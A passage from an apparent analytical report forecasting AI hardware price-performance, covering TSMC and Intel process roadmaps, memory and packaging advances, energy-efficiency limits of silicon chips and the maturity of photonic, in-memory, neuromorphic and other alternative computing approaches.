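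The evidence on yield is less complete than the evidence on schedule. TSMC reports a yield of close to 90 per cent on a 256-megabit memory array, a standard test pattern much smaller than an AI processor. With the same density of defects, a chip ten times the size of the pattern would yield about 35 per cent (0.9^10). Designers can recover some of the faulty chips by switching off damaged sections, and TSMC has two years to reduce defects.

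A14's claimed energy saving over N2 is in line with past gains. Cutting power by 25 to 30 per cent gives 1.33 to 1.43 times the performance per watt. Over the three years between N2 and A14, that is 10 to 13 per cent a year, close to the 10 per cent that Dally attributes to past manufacturing improvements. Density growth, however, has slowed sharply, from 31 per cent a year between Nvidia's V100 and H100 to about 6 per cent a year (20 per cent over three years) between N2 and A14.

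TSMC has also scheduled smaller improvements. N2U, due in 2028, offers 3 to 4 per cent more speed or 8 to 10 per cent less power than N2P, a version of N2. A13, due in 2029, takes 6 per cent less area than A14.

### Power delivery from the back of the chip

Chips have traditionally carried power and signals through the same layers of wiring above the transistors. Backside power delivery moves the power wires beneath the transistors, which leaves more room for signals and gives the current a shorter, wider path. A processor that draws 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts needs 1,250 amps. If the power wiring has a resistance of 20 millionths of an ohm, it loses 25 millivolts and turns 31 watts into heat, and halving the resistance would halve both losses.

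Sean (2026) notes in *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* that Intel already ships this technology in its 18A process. TSMC's version, Super Power Rail, will first appear in A16. TSMC claims that A16 will offer 8 to 10 per cent more speed or 15 to 20 per cent less power than N2P, with 7 to 10 per cent more transistors in the same area. 大原 (2026), analysing TSMC's conference paper in *TSMCのA16プロセスの詳細が判明！*, suggests that most of the gain may come from the power wiring, since the transistors seem to have changed little. Intel's early version raised the number of wiring layers from 15 to 18, while TSMC's diagram of A16 shows the number staying at 19. If the diagram is accurate, having fewer extra layers would limit the added cost.

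Reports conflict on when A16 will enter volume production. TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) reported in April that the date had slipped from 2026 to 2027. In August, 황 (2026), in *TSMC, 1.6나노 A16 개발·검증 성공⋯4분기 양산 전망*, cited a Taiwanese newspaper's report that TSMC had finished validating the process and would start volume production in the fourth quarter of 2026. According to Sean, A16 was still not earning revenue by mid-November. The reports may conflict only because they define volume production differently, and 2027 is the safer date for a forecast. TSMC will then add Super Power Rail to the A14 family with A12, scheduled for 2029.

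### High-NA lithography

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier. The smallest feature a machine can print is:

Feature size = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Numerical aperture measures the range of angles from which the optics collect light, and k depends on the manufacturing process. High-NA machines raise the aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. With a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and k at 0.3, the smallest feature shrinks from about 12 nanometres to 7. One exposure can then print patterns that previously required several.

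*Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) gives the price of a High-NA EUV machine as $380 million. *Intel Sets Chipmaking Milestone With First High NA EUV Tool* (Killian, 2025) reports a speed of 175 wafers an hour. If the machine runs 80 per cent of the time for five years, its purchase price adds about $62 to each exposure, or about $124 at half that output. The machine saves money only if it replaces enough ordinary exposures and the steps between them.

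In July 2026, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was using High-NA in volume production of some Panther Lake laptop processors. Intel confirmed to Cutress that these are products on their way to customers, not test chips. High-NA prints only selected layers of these small processors. Intel has qualified both High-NA and ordinary EUV machines to print those layers, with matching yields, so the finished chips are no denser than before. The immediate benefit is more factory output. ASML (2026) later reported a total of more than a million wafers, but this includes machine testing and research.

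A High-NA machine using today's masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern) exposes only half the usual area, which is too small for a die like the H100's. Designers of large AI chips must therefore divide the chip into smaller dies or stitch two exposures together. Intel and ASML are working on masks twice as long, which would remove the problem but require new equipment throughout the mask industry.

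TSMC is adopting High-NA more slowly. Its A12 and A13 processes will not use it, according to TrendForce. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports from TSMC's October call with investors that the company plans to adopt High-NA machines in 2030 and larger masks in 2031. Wei said the technology would be mature by then and cheap enough for volume production. Intel expects to use High-NA much more heavily in its 14A process, which Killian expects to enter production in the first half of 2027. Intel has said that a 14A wafer will cost more than an 18A wafer.

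### Stacked transistors and atom-thin channels

Digital circuits pair two types of transistor, one that conducts when its gate voltage is high and one that conducts when it is low. Manufacturers currently place them side by side. A stacked complementary transistor, usually called a CFET, puts one on top of the other. If the pair took up the space of a single transistor, density would double, but the lower transistor needs its own connections, which take up some of the space saved.

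Intel, Samsung and TSMC have all shown small working CFETs at research conferences, which places the technology in the third grade. TSMC's 2026 roadmap, which runs to 2029, does not include CFETs. Futurum Group's *Will Intel Foundry’s High-NA EUV Lead Compound Into a 14A Advantage?* (2026) mentions IBM's stacked design, called nanostack, and "Hyper-NA" machines with a still larger aperture among the steps that could follow High-NA. The list is part of a discussion of Intel's long-term position and is not a production commitment.

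Two-dimensional channel materials are further from production. As a silicon transistor gets shorter, its gate loses control of current that flows deep in the channel. A channel only a few atoms thick avoids this problem because its current all flows close to the gate. The leading candidates, molybdenum disulphide and tungsten diselenide, are fragile. In December 2025, Intel and the Belgian research centre imec presented a way to etch openings for metal contacts without damaging these materials, using processes suited to the 300-millimetre wafers of commercial factories. As Killian points out, the advance was in manufacturability. It covers some of the steps needed to make such a transistor, and a processor would need billions of these transistors to work together. The technology belongs in the third grade, and a forecast should not assign it a numerical gain yet.

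### New memory generations and direct bonding

Memory makers are adding faster connections to HBM and stacking more layers. HBM4 has 2,048 data connections per stack, twice as many as its predecessor. At 8 billion bits per second each, they carry about 2 terabytes per second. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the 12-layer version is in mass production and that customers are testing a 16-layer, 48-gigabyte version. The extra layers raise capacity by a third but do not by themselves add bandwidth.

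Height limits the number of layers. A stack can be no taller than the processor beside it, which is 775 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) thick. With 16 layers, each layer and the gap below it can take up at most 48 microns, and with 20 layers, 39. Current stacks use tiny solder bumps in the gaps. Direct bonding, which the industry calls hybrid bonding, removes them. A manufacturer polishes two chips until their surfaces vary by no more than about 0.2 nanometres, presses them together and heats them so that their copper contacts expand and join. A single dust particle can spoil many connections at once.

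Direct bonding is already in volume production for logic chips. AMD uses it in its MI300 AI processors, and Intel began shipping it in a server processor in 2026. TSMC has reduced the spacing between connections from 9 microns in 2023 to 6, and plans 4.5 by 2029. Connection density is inversely proportional to the square of the spacing, so the planned reduction would increase density by a factor of (6 ÷ 4.5)^2 = 1.78. This agrees with the 1.8-fold gain TSMC claims for stacked A14 chips over stacked N2 chips. Imec and the equipment maker EV Group have demonstrated a spacing of 0.2 microns, but only by bonding whole wafers, a method that can join a good die to a faulty one.

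Memory makers have repeatedly postponed direct bonding. In May 2025, Samsung committed to using it in HBM4. The industry body JEDEC then raised the permitted stack height from 720 to 775 microns, which gave manufacturers room to keep using solder. Samsung now plans to use direct bonding in part of the next generation, HBM4E, according to 김 in *HBM '하이브리드 본딩' 전환 가속…삼성·SK하닉·장비사 동시 베팅*. SK hynix has ruled it out for HBM4E, so it could adopt it in HBM5 at the earliest. The company has validated a 12-layer directly bonded stack but is still trying to raise the yield.

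Counterpoint Research expects HBM5 to enter mass production in 2029 or 2030. Directly bonded memory remains in the third grade because this date is an analyst's forecast and SK hynix has not said which product will use direct bonding first. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix rethink hybrid bonding timeline for next-gen HBM*, also reports that the near-term case for direct bonding has weakened. Another rule change could delay it again, since companies are discussing a stack height limit of up to 900 microns. That would allow 45 microns per layer in a 20-layer stack, nearly as much as a 16-layer stack has now.

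### Optical links and larger packages

Electrical signals lose strength over distance, so data centres use light for longer connections. Most systems convert the signal in a removable module at the edge of a circuit board. Optical links inside the package put the converter next to the processor or network switch, which shortens the electrical path. TSMC claims that its version, COUPE, doubles power efficiency and cuts delay tenfold compared with a removable module. TSMC planned to begin production in 2026.

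Without shipment figures, the safest grade for optical data links is "scheduled for production". Converge Digest describes a sequence in which the optics start in removable modules and later move into the same package as the network switches. These links carry data between racks and do not speed up the arithmetic in a processor. Optical computing is a separate and much less mature technology. If data links use 10 per cent of a system's power, doubling their efficiency saves 5 per cent of that system's power.

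TSMC is also enlarging its packages. It now makes packages 5.5 times the reticle limit in area, and Design & Reuse's *TSMC Highlights 2nm and Advanced Packaging Progress* (2026) puts their yield above 98 per cent. A 14-reticle version, due in 2028, would hold about ten large processor dies and 20 memory stacks. If failures rise in proportion to area, its yield would be about 95 per cent. Each failure would also destroy far more silicon. The extra silicon adds to the price, as with Blackwell's second die, so any benefit per dollar comes from faster communication among the chips.

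### Training in 4-bit formats

The 16 values of a 4-bit number are too few to represent a neural network's parameters directly. Current methods therefore multiply each small group of values by a shared scale. In Nvidia's version, the available magnitudes before scaling are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. With a scale of 0.001, the value 0.0052 is rounded to 0.006, an error of 15 per cent. Such errors can disrupt training if they accumulate, so researchers round some values up or down at random to make the errors cancel on average. They also keep the most sensitive calculations in formats with more bits.

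Nvidia's researchers reported in 2025 that a model with 12 billion parameters, trained using 4-bit arithmetic on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text), performed almost as well as one trained at 8 bits. The run used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly one seven-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Leading developers seldom publish the number formats they use, so it is unclear how widely 4-bit training has spread. Chips with 4-bit arithmetic are in volume production, but the public evidence for using them to train the largest models supports only the third grade.

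If the B300's 3.1-fold speedup over 8 bits applies to 80 per cent of the calculation time and the rest stays the same, training becomes 2.2 times as fast (1 ÷ [0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 3.1]).

### Which gains lower the price of training

Increasing transistor density lowers the cost of arithmetic only if density rises faster than the price of a wafer. A14 fits 20 per cent more transistors on a wafer, so a 20 per cent increase in wafer price would leave the cost per transistor unchanged. Denser chips can still help by doing more work per package and circuit board.

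Saving energy directly reduces the cost of computing only slightly. A chip that costs $33,000 and draws 1.1 kilowatts uses about $3,100 of electricity in four years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Reducing its energy use by 30 per cent saves about $900, less than 3 per cent of the combined cost of the chip and its electricity. The saving is worth more where power is scarce, because the same supply can then run 43 per cent more chips, though the developer still has to buy them.

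More bandwidth lowers the price of training if processors are waiting for data. Raising utilisation from 35 to 42 per cent, for example, gets 1.2 times as much useful computation from the same chips. The benefit is often larger for running finished models. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. It calculated the first figure with an index that includes memory and communication between chips. Forecasts of training costs should not use the 4.6-fold rate, because it measures capacity for running models.

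Direct reductions in production cost, such as higher yields or fewer lithography steps, make training cheaper if chip companies pass on the savings. Manufacturers publish fewer numbers for these gains than for any others.

### The combined gain by 2036

| Technology | Readiness grade | Claimed gain | Type of gain | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate-all-around, TSMC N2 | In volume production | 15–20% speed (N2A over N3A) | Speed or energy | Since late 2025 |
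| Gate-all-around, TSMC A14 | Scheduled | 10–15% speed or 25–30% less power; nearly 20% density | Density, energy | 2028 |
| TSMC A13 | Scheduled | 6% less area than A14 | Density | 2029 |
| Backside power, Intel 18A | In volume production | Lower voltage loss | Energy | Now |
| Backside power, TSMC A16 | Scheduled | 8–10% speed or 15–20% less power; 7–10% density | Density, energy | 2027, originally 2026 |
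| Backside power, TSMC A12 | Scheduled | Adds backside power to A14 | Density, energy | 2029 |
| High-NA, Intel 18A | In volume production on some layers | Fewer steps, more output | Cost | Since 2026 |
| High-NA, TSMC | Scheduled, no process named | Finer patterns | Density, cost | 2030 |
| Stacked transistors | Demonstrated | At most 2-fold density, from geometry | Density | None |
| Two-dimensional channels | Demonstrated | No reliable figure | Density, energy | None |
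| HBM4, 12 layers | In volume production | Twice the data connections | Bandwidth | Now |
| HBM4, 16 layers | Scheduled | One-third more capacity | Capacity | In customer testing |
| Direct bonding, processors | In volume production | 1.8-fold connection density by 2029 | Bandwidth, energy | Now |
| Direct bonding, HBM stacks | Demonstrated | Thinner stacks, better cooling | Capacity, bandwidth | 2029–2030, analyst's estimate |
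| Optical links in the package | Scheduled | 2-fold power efficiency, one-tenth the delay | Bandwidth, energy | 2026 |
| 14-reticle packages | Scheduled | 2.5-fold area | Bandwidth | 2028 |
| 4-bit training | Demonstrated; chips in volume production | 3.1-fold rated speed over 8-bit | Number format | None for largest models |

Multiplying the claimed gains together gives an impressive but meaningless result. The upper figures for speed and power in A14 and A16 multiply to a threefold gain. Including the larger package, denser bonds, more efficient optics and 4-bit arithmetic raises it to about 85-fold, more than the 54-fold gain that 49 per cent annual growth would bring over ten years.

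Several of these gains overlap. TSMC offers more speed or lower power, but a designer who takes the full gain in one gets none in the other. A12 combines backside power with A14, so adding A16's gain to A12's would count it twice. High-NA is one way to achieve a future process's density, so its gain is already included in that density. Larger packages contain more silicon at extra cost, and better links only reduce the time processors spend waiting. The price-performance figure a forecast starts from may already include the move to 4 bits.

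A better method is to estimate how much more arithmetic the same area of logic could perform, then calculate what the whole chip would cost. The calculation starts from the B200's production cost of $6,400: $900 for logic, $2,900 for memory and $2,600 for packaging and everything else. Dean attributes a 1.7-fold gain to the move to TSMC's N3 process, of which density alone would give about 1.4-fold. The assumed improvement from N3 to A12 consists of two steps the size of the one to A14, plus one gain from backside power. Schilling (2026) reports in *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund* that TSMC claims 2.3 times the energy efficiency over the same span, which matches what those steps imply. Under these assumptions, density alone would raise arithmetic per area about 1.5-fold, and density and higher speed together would raise it 2.1-fold.

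The wafer prices below are assumptions, because the manufacturers do not publish them. In the low and central cases, memory bandwidth grows at the same rate as arithmetic performance, and bandwidth per dollar keeps improving at its past rate of 5.6 per cent a year. In the high case, developers need not increase memory spending per chip. The number format and Nvidia's percentage profit margin stay fixed.

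| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per chip, relative to B200 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Cost of logic | $2,250 | $1,800 | $1,350 |
| Cost of memory | $3,700 | $4,700 | $2,900 |
| Packaging and other costs | $2,600 | $2,600 | $2,600 |
| Total production cost | $8,550 | $9,100 | $6,850 |
| Performance per dollar, relative to B200 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Further gain from better links | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
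| Combined price-performance gain | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Technologies in the first two grades therefore support a price-performance gain of about 1.6-fold to 4-fold by 2036, with a central estimate of about twofold, or 8 per cent a year. If 4-bit training works for the largest models, a forecast that starts from 8-bit speeds could multiply that gain by up to 2.2, for a maximum of about 9-fold.

This range leaves out new circuit designs, lower profit margins and any process that TSMC has yet to announce. Unannounced processes are likely to matter, because TSMC has given dates only for processes through 2029 and will almost certainly introduce others before 2036. Two more steps the size of A14 would multiply arithmetic per chip by a further 1.8. In the central case, with wafer costs another 50% higher, performance per dollar would rise only from 2.1 to about 2.5 times today's level, because most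 of the extra money would go on memory. In the high case, it would rise from 4 to nearly 7 times today's level.

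## Checking the limits of silicon and the alternatives to it

A forecast that runs to 2050 or 2100 extends decades beyond manufacturers' production plans, so it helps to know how much improvement physics still allows. Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated this in two ways, by extending the trends in the size and number of a chip's parts and by calculating the least energy an operation can use.

### Where shrinking transistors would lead

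Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 study by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, fits a model to 1,948 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. Two features explain 95 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of speed. One is the number of cores, the small units that calculate in parallel. The other is process size, the length in nanometres that manufacturers use to name a process:

log10 (FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log10 (cores) − 0.40 × log10 (process size)

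Ten times as many cores make a chip 8.3 times as fast, while a tenfold smaller process with the same number of cores makes it only 2.5 times as fast. In this model, smaller transistors help mainly because they leave room for more cores.

The model extends both trends until each reaches a limit. Transistors stop shrinking at a size between roughly that of a silicon atom and 3 nanometres. After that, designers can add cores only by building each one from fewer transistors, and no chip in the data has fewer than 600,000 per core. Across 1,000 simulations with different values for the limits, the median date is 2030 for the first limit and 2033 for the second. Progress stops between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 32-bit operations per second.

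Chips have already entered that range. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second on this measure, which excludes tensor cores, and AMD rates its MI300X, released in 2023, at about 1.6 × 10^14. But the MI300X stacks some of its dies, and the model does not account for stacked designs. The ceiling is also of little use for judging AI training, because the H100's tensor cores perform 16-bit operations about 15 times as fast as the rest of the chip performs 32-bit ones.

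The predicted dates depend on process names, which no longer describe anything on the chip. The median limit in the model is 1.5 nanometres. TSMC's A14 process is named for 1.4 nanometres, so by name it will pass that limit in 2028. But neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart in a "3-nanometre" process, and a 2022 industry roadmap forecasts a distance of 38 nanometres in 2037. The forecast also depends on which chips are used to fit the trend line. When Epoch AI used the median chip rather than the fastest ones, the model predicted that progress would stop between 2032 and 2044 at up to 5 × 10^15 operations per second, even though the physical limits were the same. The researchers have more confidence in the version for the fastest chips.

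The study also converts its ceiling to 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, which would be fairly close to the maximum of 10^24 in Cotra's forecast, but the conversion appears to be mistaken. A chip that runs at 10^14 FLOP/s for three years performs 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the published figures seem to be the lifetime output of a whole chip. If the chip costs $5,000, the price Epoch AI assumed in its Direct Approach, the ceiling is between 2 × 10^18 and 2 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar. That is 50,000 to 500,000 times below Cotra's maximum, though shorter number formats would narrow the gap.

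### How little energy an operation can use

The second estimate comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips. Its transistors and wires store electric charge, and almost all the energy in that charge turns into heat each time a circuit switches. The energy per operation is therefore:

Energy = (energy per transistor switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

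Capacitance measures how much charge a wire holds at a given voltage. The researchers left out leakage, the current that escapes through transistors that are switched off, because it would be small in a well-designed chip. They then set a range for each of the other quantities:

| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 joules | Physical minimum, plus a margin for reliability |
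| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier of about 300 transistors, with varying overhead |
| Capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre | Today's value or up to ten times better |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the distance between transistor gates |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | At least one per switch |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Published lower limits and the industry roadmap |

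Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information must release at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat at room temperature. A transistor working this close to the physical minimum would often switch by accident, so the range begins about ten times higher.

With every input at the geometric middle of its range, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10^−17 joules per operation, which allows about 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. The researchers instead drew many random values from the ranges and got a lower central estimate, 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. It is lower because in most draws one of the two uses much more energy than the other, and the larger figure determines the total.

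One standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five, so the limit could easily be 10^15 or 2 × 10^16. The low end deserves some weight because the wire lengths describe only the arithmetic circuits. Reading a 4-bit value from ordinary memory currently takes about 20 picojoules (5 per bit), which is enough energy for almost 100,000 operations at the central limit. Unless memory also improved greatly, a chip would have to use each value it reads tens of thousands of times to get near the limit.

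### How much of the room is gone

In 2023, the H100 performed about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. To compare this with a 4-bit limit, Ho and colleagues assume that the energy of an operation rises with the square of the number of bits, as the work of multiplication does. Under this assumption, a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the limit for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10^14 per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency.

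Nvidia's B300 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second on 1,100 watts, or 2.0 × 10^12 per joule. That is 1.4 times as efficient as the H100, and efficiency could still rise about 145-fold before reaching the limit. On a log scale, manufacturers have achieved only 7 per cent of the possible improvement over the H100.

At 4 bits, by contrast, the B300 performs 1.4 × 10^13 operations per joule, which leaves room for improvement by a factor of about 345. Going from 16 bits to 4 makes the B300 6.7 times as efficient, while the theory allows 16 times. Designers could in principle recover the difference, but part of it comes from the energy used to move data and issue instructions, which doesn't fall with the square of the number of bits.

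The 16-bit efficiency of Nvidia's best chips has risen 55 per cent a year. At that rate, the 145-fold gain needed to reach the limit would take about 11 years. It would take 19 years if efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, the longer trend that Ho and colleagues cite for 32-bit calculations, and more than 50 at the 10 per cent a year that Dally attributes to manufacturing alone.

### Testing Cotra's ceiling

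The energy limit provides a direct test of Cotra's maximum of 10^24 FLOP per dollar, because no buyer can pay less than the cost of the electricity. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 20 kilowatt-hours, or 7.2 × 10^7 joules. At 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule:

7.2 × 10^7 × 4.7 × 10^15 = 3.4 × 10^23 operations per dollar

Even with free chips, buildings and cooling, this is a third of Cotra's maximum. But the shortfall is smaller than the uncertainty in the limit. If the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, the true limit has about a one-in-four chance of being high enough to allow 10^24.

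The test also favors Cotra because it counts 4-bit operations. Her FLOP probably use more than 4 bits, since her list of expected gains includes a move from 16-bit to 8-bit calculations.

| Number format | Operations per dollar of electricity | Shortfall from 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 3.4 × 10^23 | 3-fold |
| 8 bits | 8.5 × 10^22 | 12-fold |
| 16 bits | 2.1 × 10^22 | 47-fold |

The lower ceiling matters most for the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP. With Cotra's own maximum, the largest budget in 2100 could barely pay for it. At the 16-bit limit, the same budget with the full algorithmic gain comes to 4.6 × 10^39 FLOP, about 22 times too little. That is still hundreds of times more than her central estimate of 10^37 FLOP for tasks with slow feedback.

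The energy limit hardly matters for the next decade. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, it rises 16-fold in ten years. Ho and colleagues put the cost of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000, at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. The same computation would then have to cost a sixteenth of the combined total, or about $2,060. If half of that went on electricity, chips would need to be only three times as efficient as the H100. If price-performance instead grew by 49 per cent a year, it would rise 54-fold, and chips would need to be ten times as efficient. Both improvements are far below the 207-fold limit.

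Over 30 years, twelve doublings would make a 4,096-fold gain and reduce the $33,000 to about $8, but electricity alone would cost more than $14 at the energy limit. On these figures, the limit would end growth by about 2051 at Cotra's rate and by about 2042 at 49 per cent a year, even if the chips were free.

### Computing with light

Ho and colleagues' limit applies to digital chips that discard their energy at every switch and keep memory separate from logic. Several technologies violate one of these conditions, and photonic computing has the most measured results among them.

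A photonic processor represents numbers by the strength or timing of light waves. The light passes through a grid of components that each weaken or redirect it by a set amount, which multiplies the number by a stored value. Detectors then add up the light that reaches them. A grid with 128 inputs and 128 outputs performs 16,384 multiplications in a single pass, and the light loses little energy.

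The best-documented result comes from the company Lightmatter. Its processor has four such grids and, according to Lightmatter's *a new kind of computer*, performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. Physics World reports that the processor ran ResNet, an image-recognition network, and BERT, an early language model. Most photonic demonstrations have not run real AI models like these.

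Lightmatter's processor performs about 8 × 10^11 operations per joule. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 performs almost as many, and the H100 performs 1.7 times as many. The H100 is also about 15 times as fast. Each of Lightmatter's grids measures 14 by 25 millimetres, so the H100 performs some 26 times as many operations per square millimetre. Optical parts can't shrink much to close this gap, because a channel for light can't be much narrower than the light's wavelength, which is hundreds of nanometres. An optical processor can send several colours of light through the same grid at once, which raises its output but requires more lasers and detectors.

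Most of the difficulty is in converting data between digital and analog form. Computers store data digitally, so a photonic processor has to convert every input to an analog signal and every output back. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) puts the energy used at about 15 femtojoules (10^−15 joules) per conversion step at a billion samples per second. An 8-bit conversion counts as 256 steps, one for each value it can distinguish, so it uses about 3.8 picojoules. At ten billion samples per second, the conversion back to digital uses more than three times as much energy.

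A larger grid spreads the energy used for conversion over more arithmetic. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a processor that fits in a standard server rack and runs neural networks from PyTorch, a common programming tool, but has only nine inputs and three outputs. If each conversion took 3.8 picojoules, the converters alone would use 0.85 picojoules per operation, counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation. The H100 uses 0.35 picojoules in total at 8 bits. In a grid of 128 by 128, the converters' share falls to 0.03 picojoules, well below the H100's total. Lightmatter's whole processor still uses 1.2 picojoules per 16-bit operation, so lasers, control circuits and other overheads must account for much of its energy use.

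Published claims for photonic efficiency often leave out these overheads. *Scalable photonic reservoir computing for parallel machine learning tasks* gives 4.4 femtojoules per operation, 80 times as efficient as the H100 at 8 bits, but counts only the processing unit. The review *What is next for LLMs?* states that the most advanced photonic systems already surpass electronic ones by orders of magnitude. But its figure for an Nvidia chip is only 0.63 trillion operations per joule, less than half the H100's efficiency at 16 bits and about a twentieth of the B300's at 4 bits. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) is more convincing. It attributes the wide spread of reported results mainly to different evaluation methods, and argues that the "system tax" of converters, lasers, calibration and memory decides whether a device is useful.

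Direct comparisons also need checking. *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026) compares a photonic design with an A100 on a large image model and finds that the A100 uses 6.7 times as much energy. But an FPGA, an electronic chip that users can rewire, uses only 1.4 times as much as the photonic design, so most of the advantage over the A100 does not come from using light. The published numbers are also hard to believe. The paper reports that the A100 uses 14,490 microjoules in 0.58 seconds, which averages 0.025 watts, while the chip can draw 400 watts.

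Photonic computing belongs in the third readiness grade, "demonstrated in a laboratory", because no photonic processor has yet been shown to beat current chips on a large model with every overhead included. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an analysis of Transformers on optical hardware, which found that light saves energy mainly when models and batches of data are very large. That suits AI companies, but the optical grids would have to be much bigger than today's. The same survey notes that Lightmatter, which has raised $850 million, has recently released mostly optical links between chips, so its funding is weak evidence for optical computing.

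### Computing inside or beside the memory

Analog in-memory computing avoids moving stored values by multiplying and adding in the memory itself. It stores each value as the electrical conductance of a memory cell in a grid. The processor applies the inputs as voltages, and the current through each cell is the product of voltage and conductance. The currents from each column flow into a shared wire, where they add together.

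Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) write in *AI+HW 2035* that in-memory designs, both analog and digital, have the best energy efficiency and computing density available today, but that scaling them to larger models remains a significant challenge. Cell conductances drift over time, vary from cell to cell and respond unevenly to voltage. Analog grids, like photonic ones, also need converters at their edges, and if the energy per step is fixed, each extra bit of precision doubles the energy per conversion. Training is harder than running a finished model because the processor must also rewrite the cells repeatedly and precisely. The technology falls into the third grade for large AI processors. Its best prospects are in small devices that run fixed models.

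Neuromorphic computing borrows features of the brain. Some designs send brief pulses between artificial neurons and use energy mainly when a neuron fires, while others place memory and arithmetic close together. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that NorthPole, a chip of the second kind, is up to five times as energy-efficient as the H100 on vision tasks, and describes it as moving towards production. This efficiency gain is the strongest measured advantage over a modern GPU among the alternatives.

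A fivefold gain is much less than the 207-fold gain that remained for conventional chips in 2023, so NorthPole doesn't show that neuromorphic designs can pass the silicon limit. It also only runs trained models. A forecast of training compute needs evidence that such a chip can train a large model, and that evidence is missing. The third grade is appropriate here too. NorthPole is digital and avoids most of the energy used in conversion, but a model too large for one chip's memory must be spread over many chips, and the links between them also use energy.

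### Superconducting, reversible and thermodynamic computing

The case for three other approaches rests more on arguments from physics than on measured AI workloads. Researchers have built basic circuits of each kind but no processor large enough to be useful for training, so for training they belong in the fourth grade, "proposed".

Superconducting circuits conduct electricity without resistance and can switch with very little energy, typically at about 4 degrees above absolute zero. At that temperature, even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work for every joule of heat it removes, and real ones need several times more. A superconducting chip must therefore use less than a seventy-fifth of the energy of an ordinary chip to save any energy overall. Cooling also doesn't reduce the total energy needed to meet Landauer's limit, the minimum heat released per erased bit. That minimum is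 75 times lower at 4 degrees than at 300, but a perfect refrigerator raises the total by the same factor. Memory is another obstacle, since data must travel between the cold processor and warm storage.

Reversible computing aims to recover the energy used in each switch. A circuit that moves charge slowly loses less energy as heat, and one that never erases information can in principle use less energy than Landauer's limit. If the loss falls in proportion to speed, a chip that runs ten times slower uses a tenth of the energy per operation, but the developer needs ten times as many chips to match the original speed. To replace one H100, the electricity bill would fall from $3,000 to $300, while the hardware bill would rise from $30,000 to $300,000. Reversible computing therefore makes sense only once electricity costs much more than chips. Engineers would also have to redesign circuits so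 that signals arrive at precisely the right times.

Thermodynamic computing uses random heat fluctuations to generate samples. Engineers build a circuit whose random states follow a chosen probability distribution, then read out those states. This could suit AI methods that generate many random samples, but the matrix multiplications of a standard language model are a different kind of task. The approach still needs a programmable device of useful size and an AI method that benefits from it. Temperature changes and differences between components distort the results, and every sample has to be converted to digital form.

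| Technology | Readiness grade | Best result on an AI workload | Missing step | Main conversion or cooling cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photonic | Demonstrated | ResNet and BERT at about the A100's efficiency | Whole-system gain on a large model | About 3.8 picojoules per 8-bit conversion |
| Analog in-memory | Demonstrated | High efficiency on small models | Stable, precise cells; training | Converters at the edges of each grid |
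| Neuromorphic | Demonstrated | Up to 5 times the H100's efficiency on vision | Training large models | Links between chips |
| Superconducting | Proposed | None established | Large circuits and dense memory | At least 74 joules per joule of heat |
| Reversible | Proposed | None established | Full processor at useful speed | More chips, because each runs slowly |
| Thermodynamic | Proposed | None established | Programmable device and a suitable AI method | Reading out every sample |

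None of these results supports a numerical estimate of gains in training price-performance. NorthPole's fivefold advantage is in energy efficiency. If a chip cost as much as an H100 and trained models at the same speed with a fifth of the energy, the combined cost of the chip and its electricity would fall by only 7 per cent.

### A thousandfold in ten years

*AI+HW 2035*, published in March 2026, sets a target of making AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient within ten years, which is much more ambitious than the evidence above would suggest. The paper came out of a workshop sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, and its authors include researchers from Nvidia, Google, AMD and many universities. They expect a 100-fold gain in five years with high confidence and a 1,000-fold gain in six to ten years with moderate confidence.

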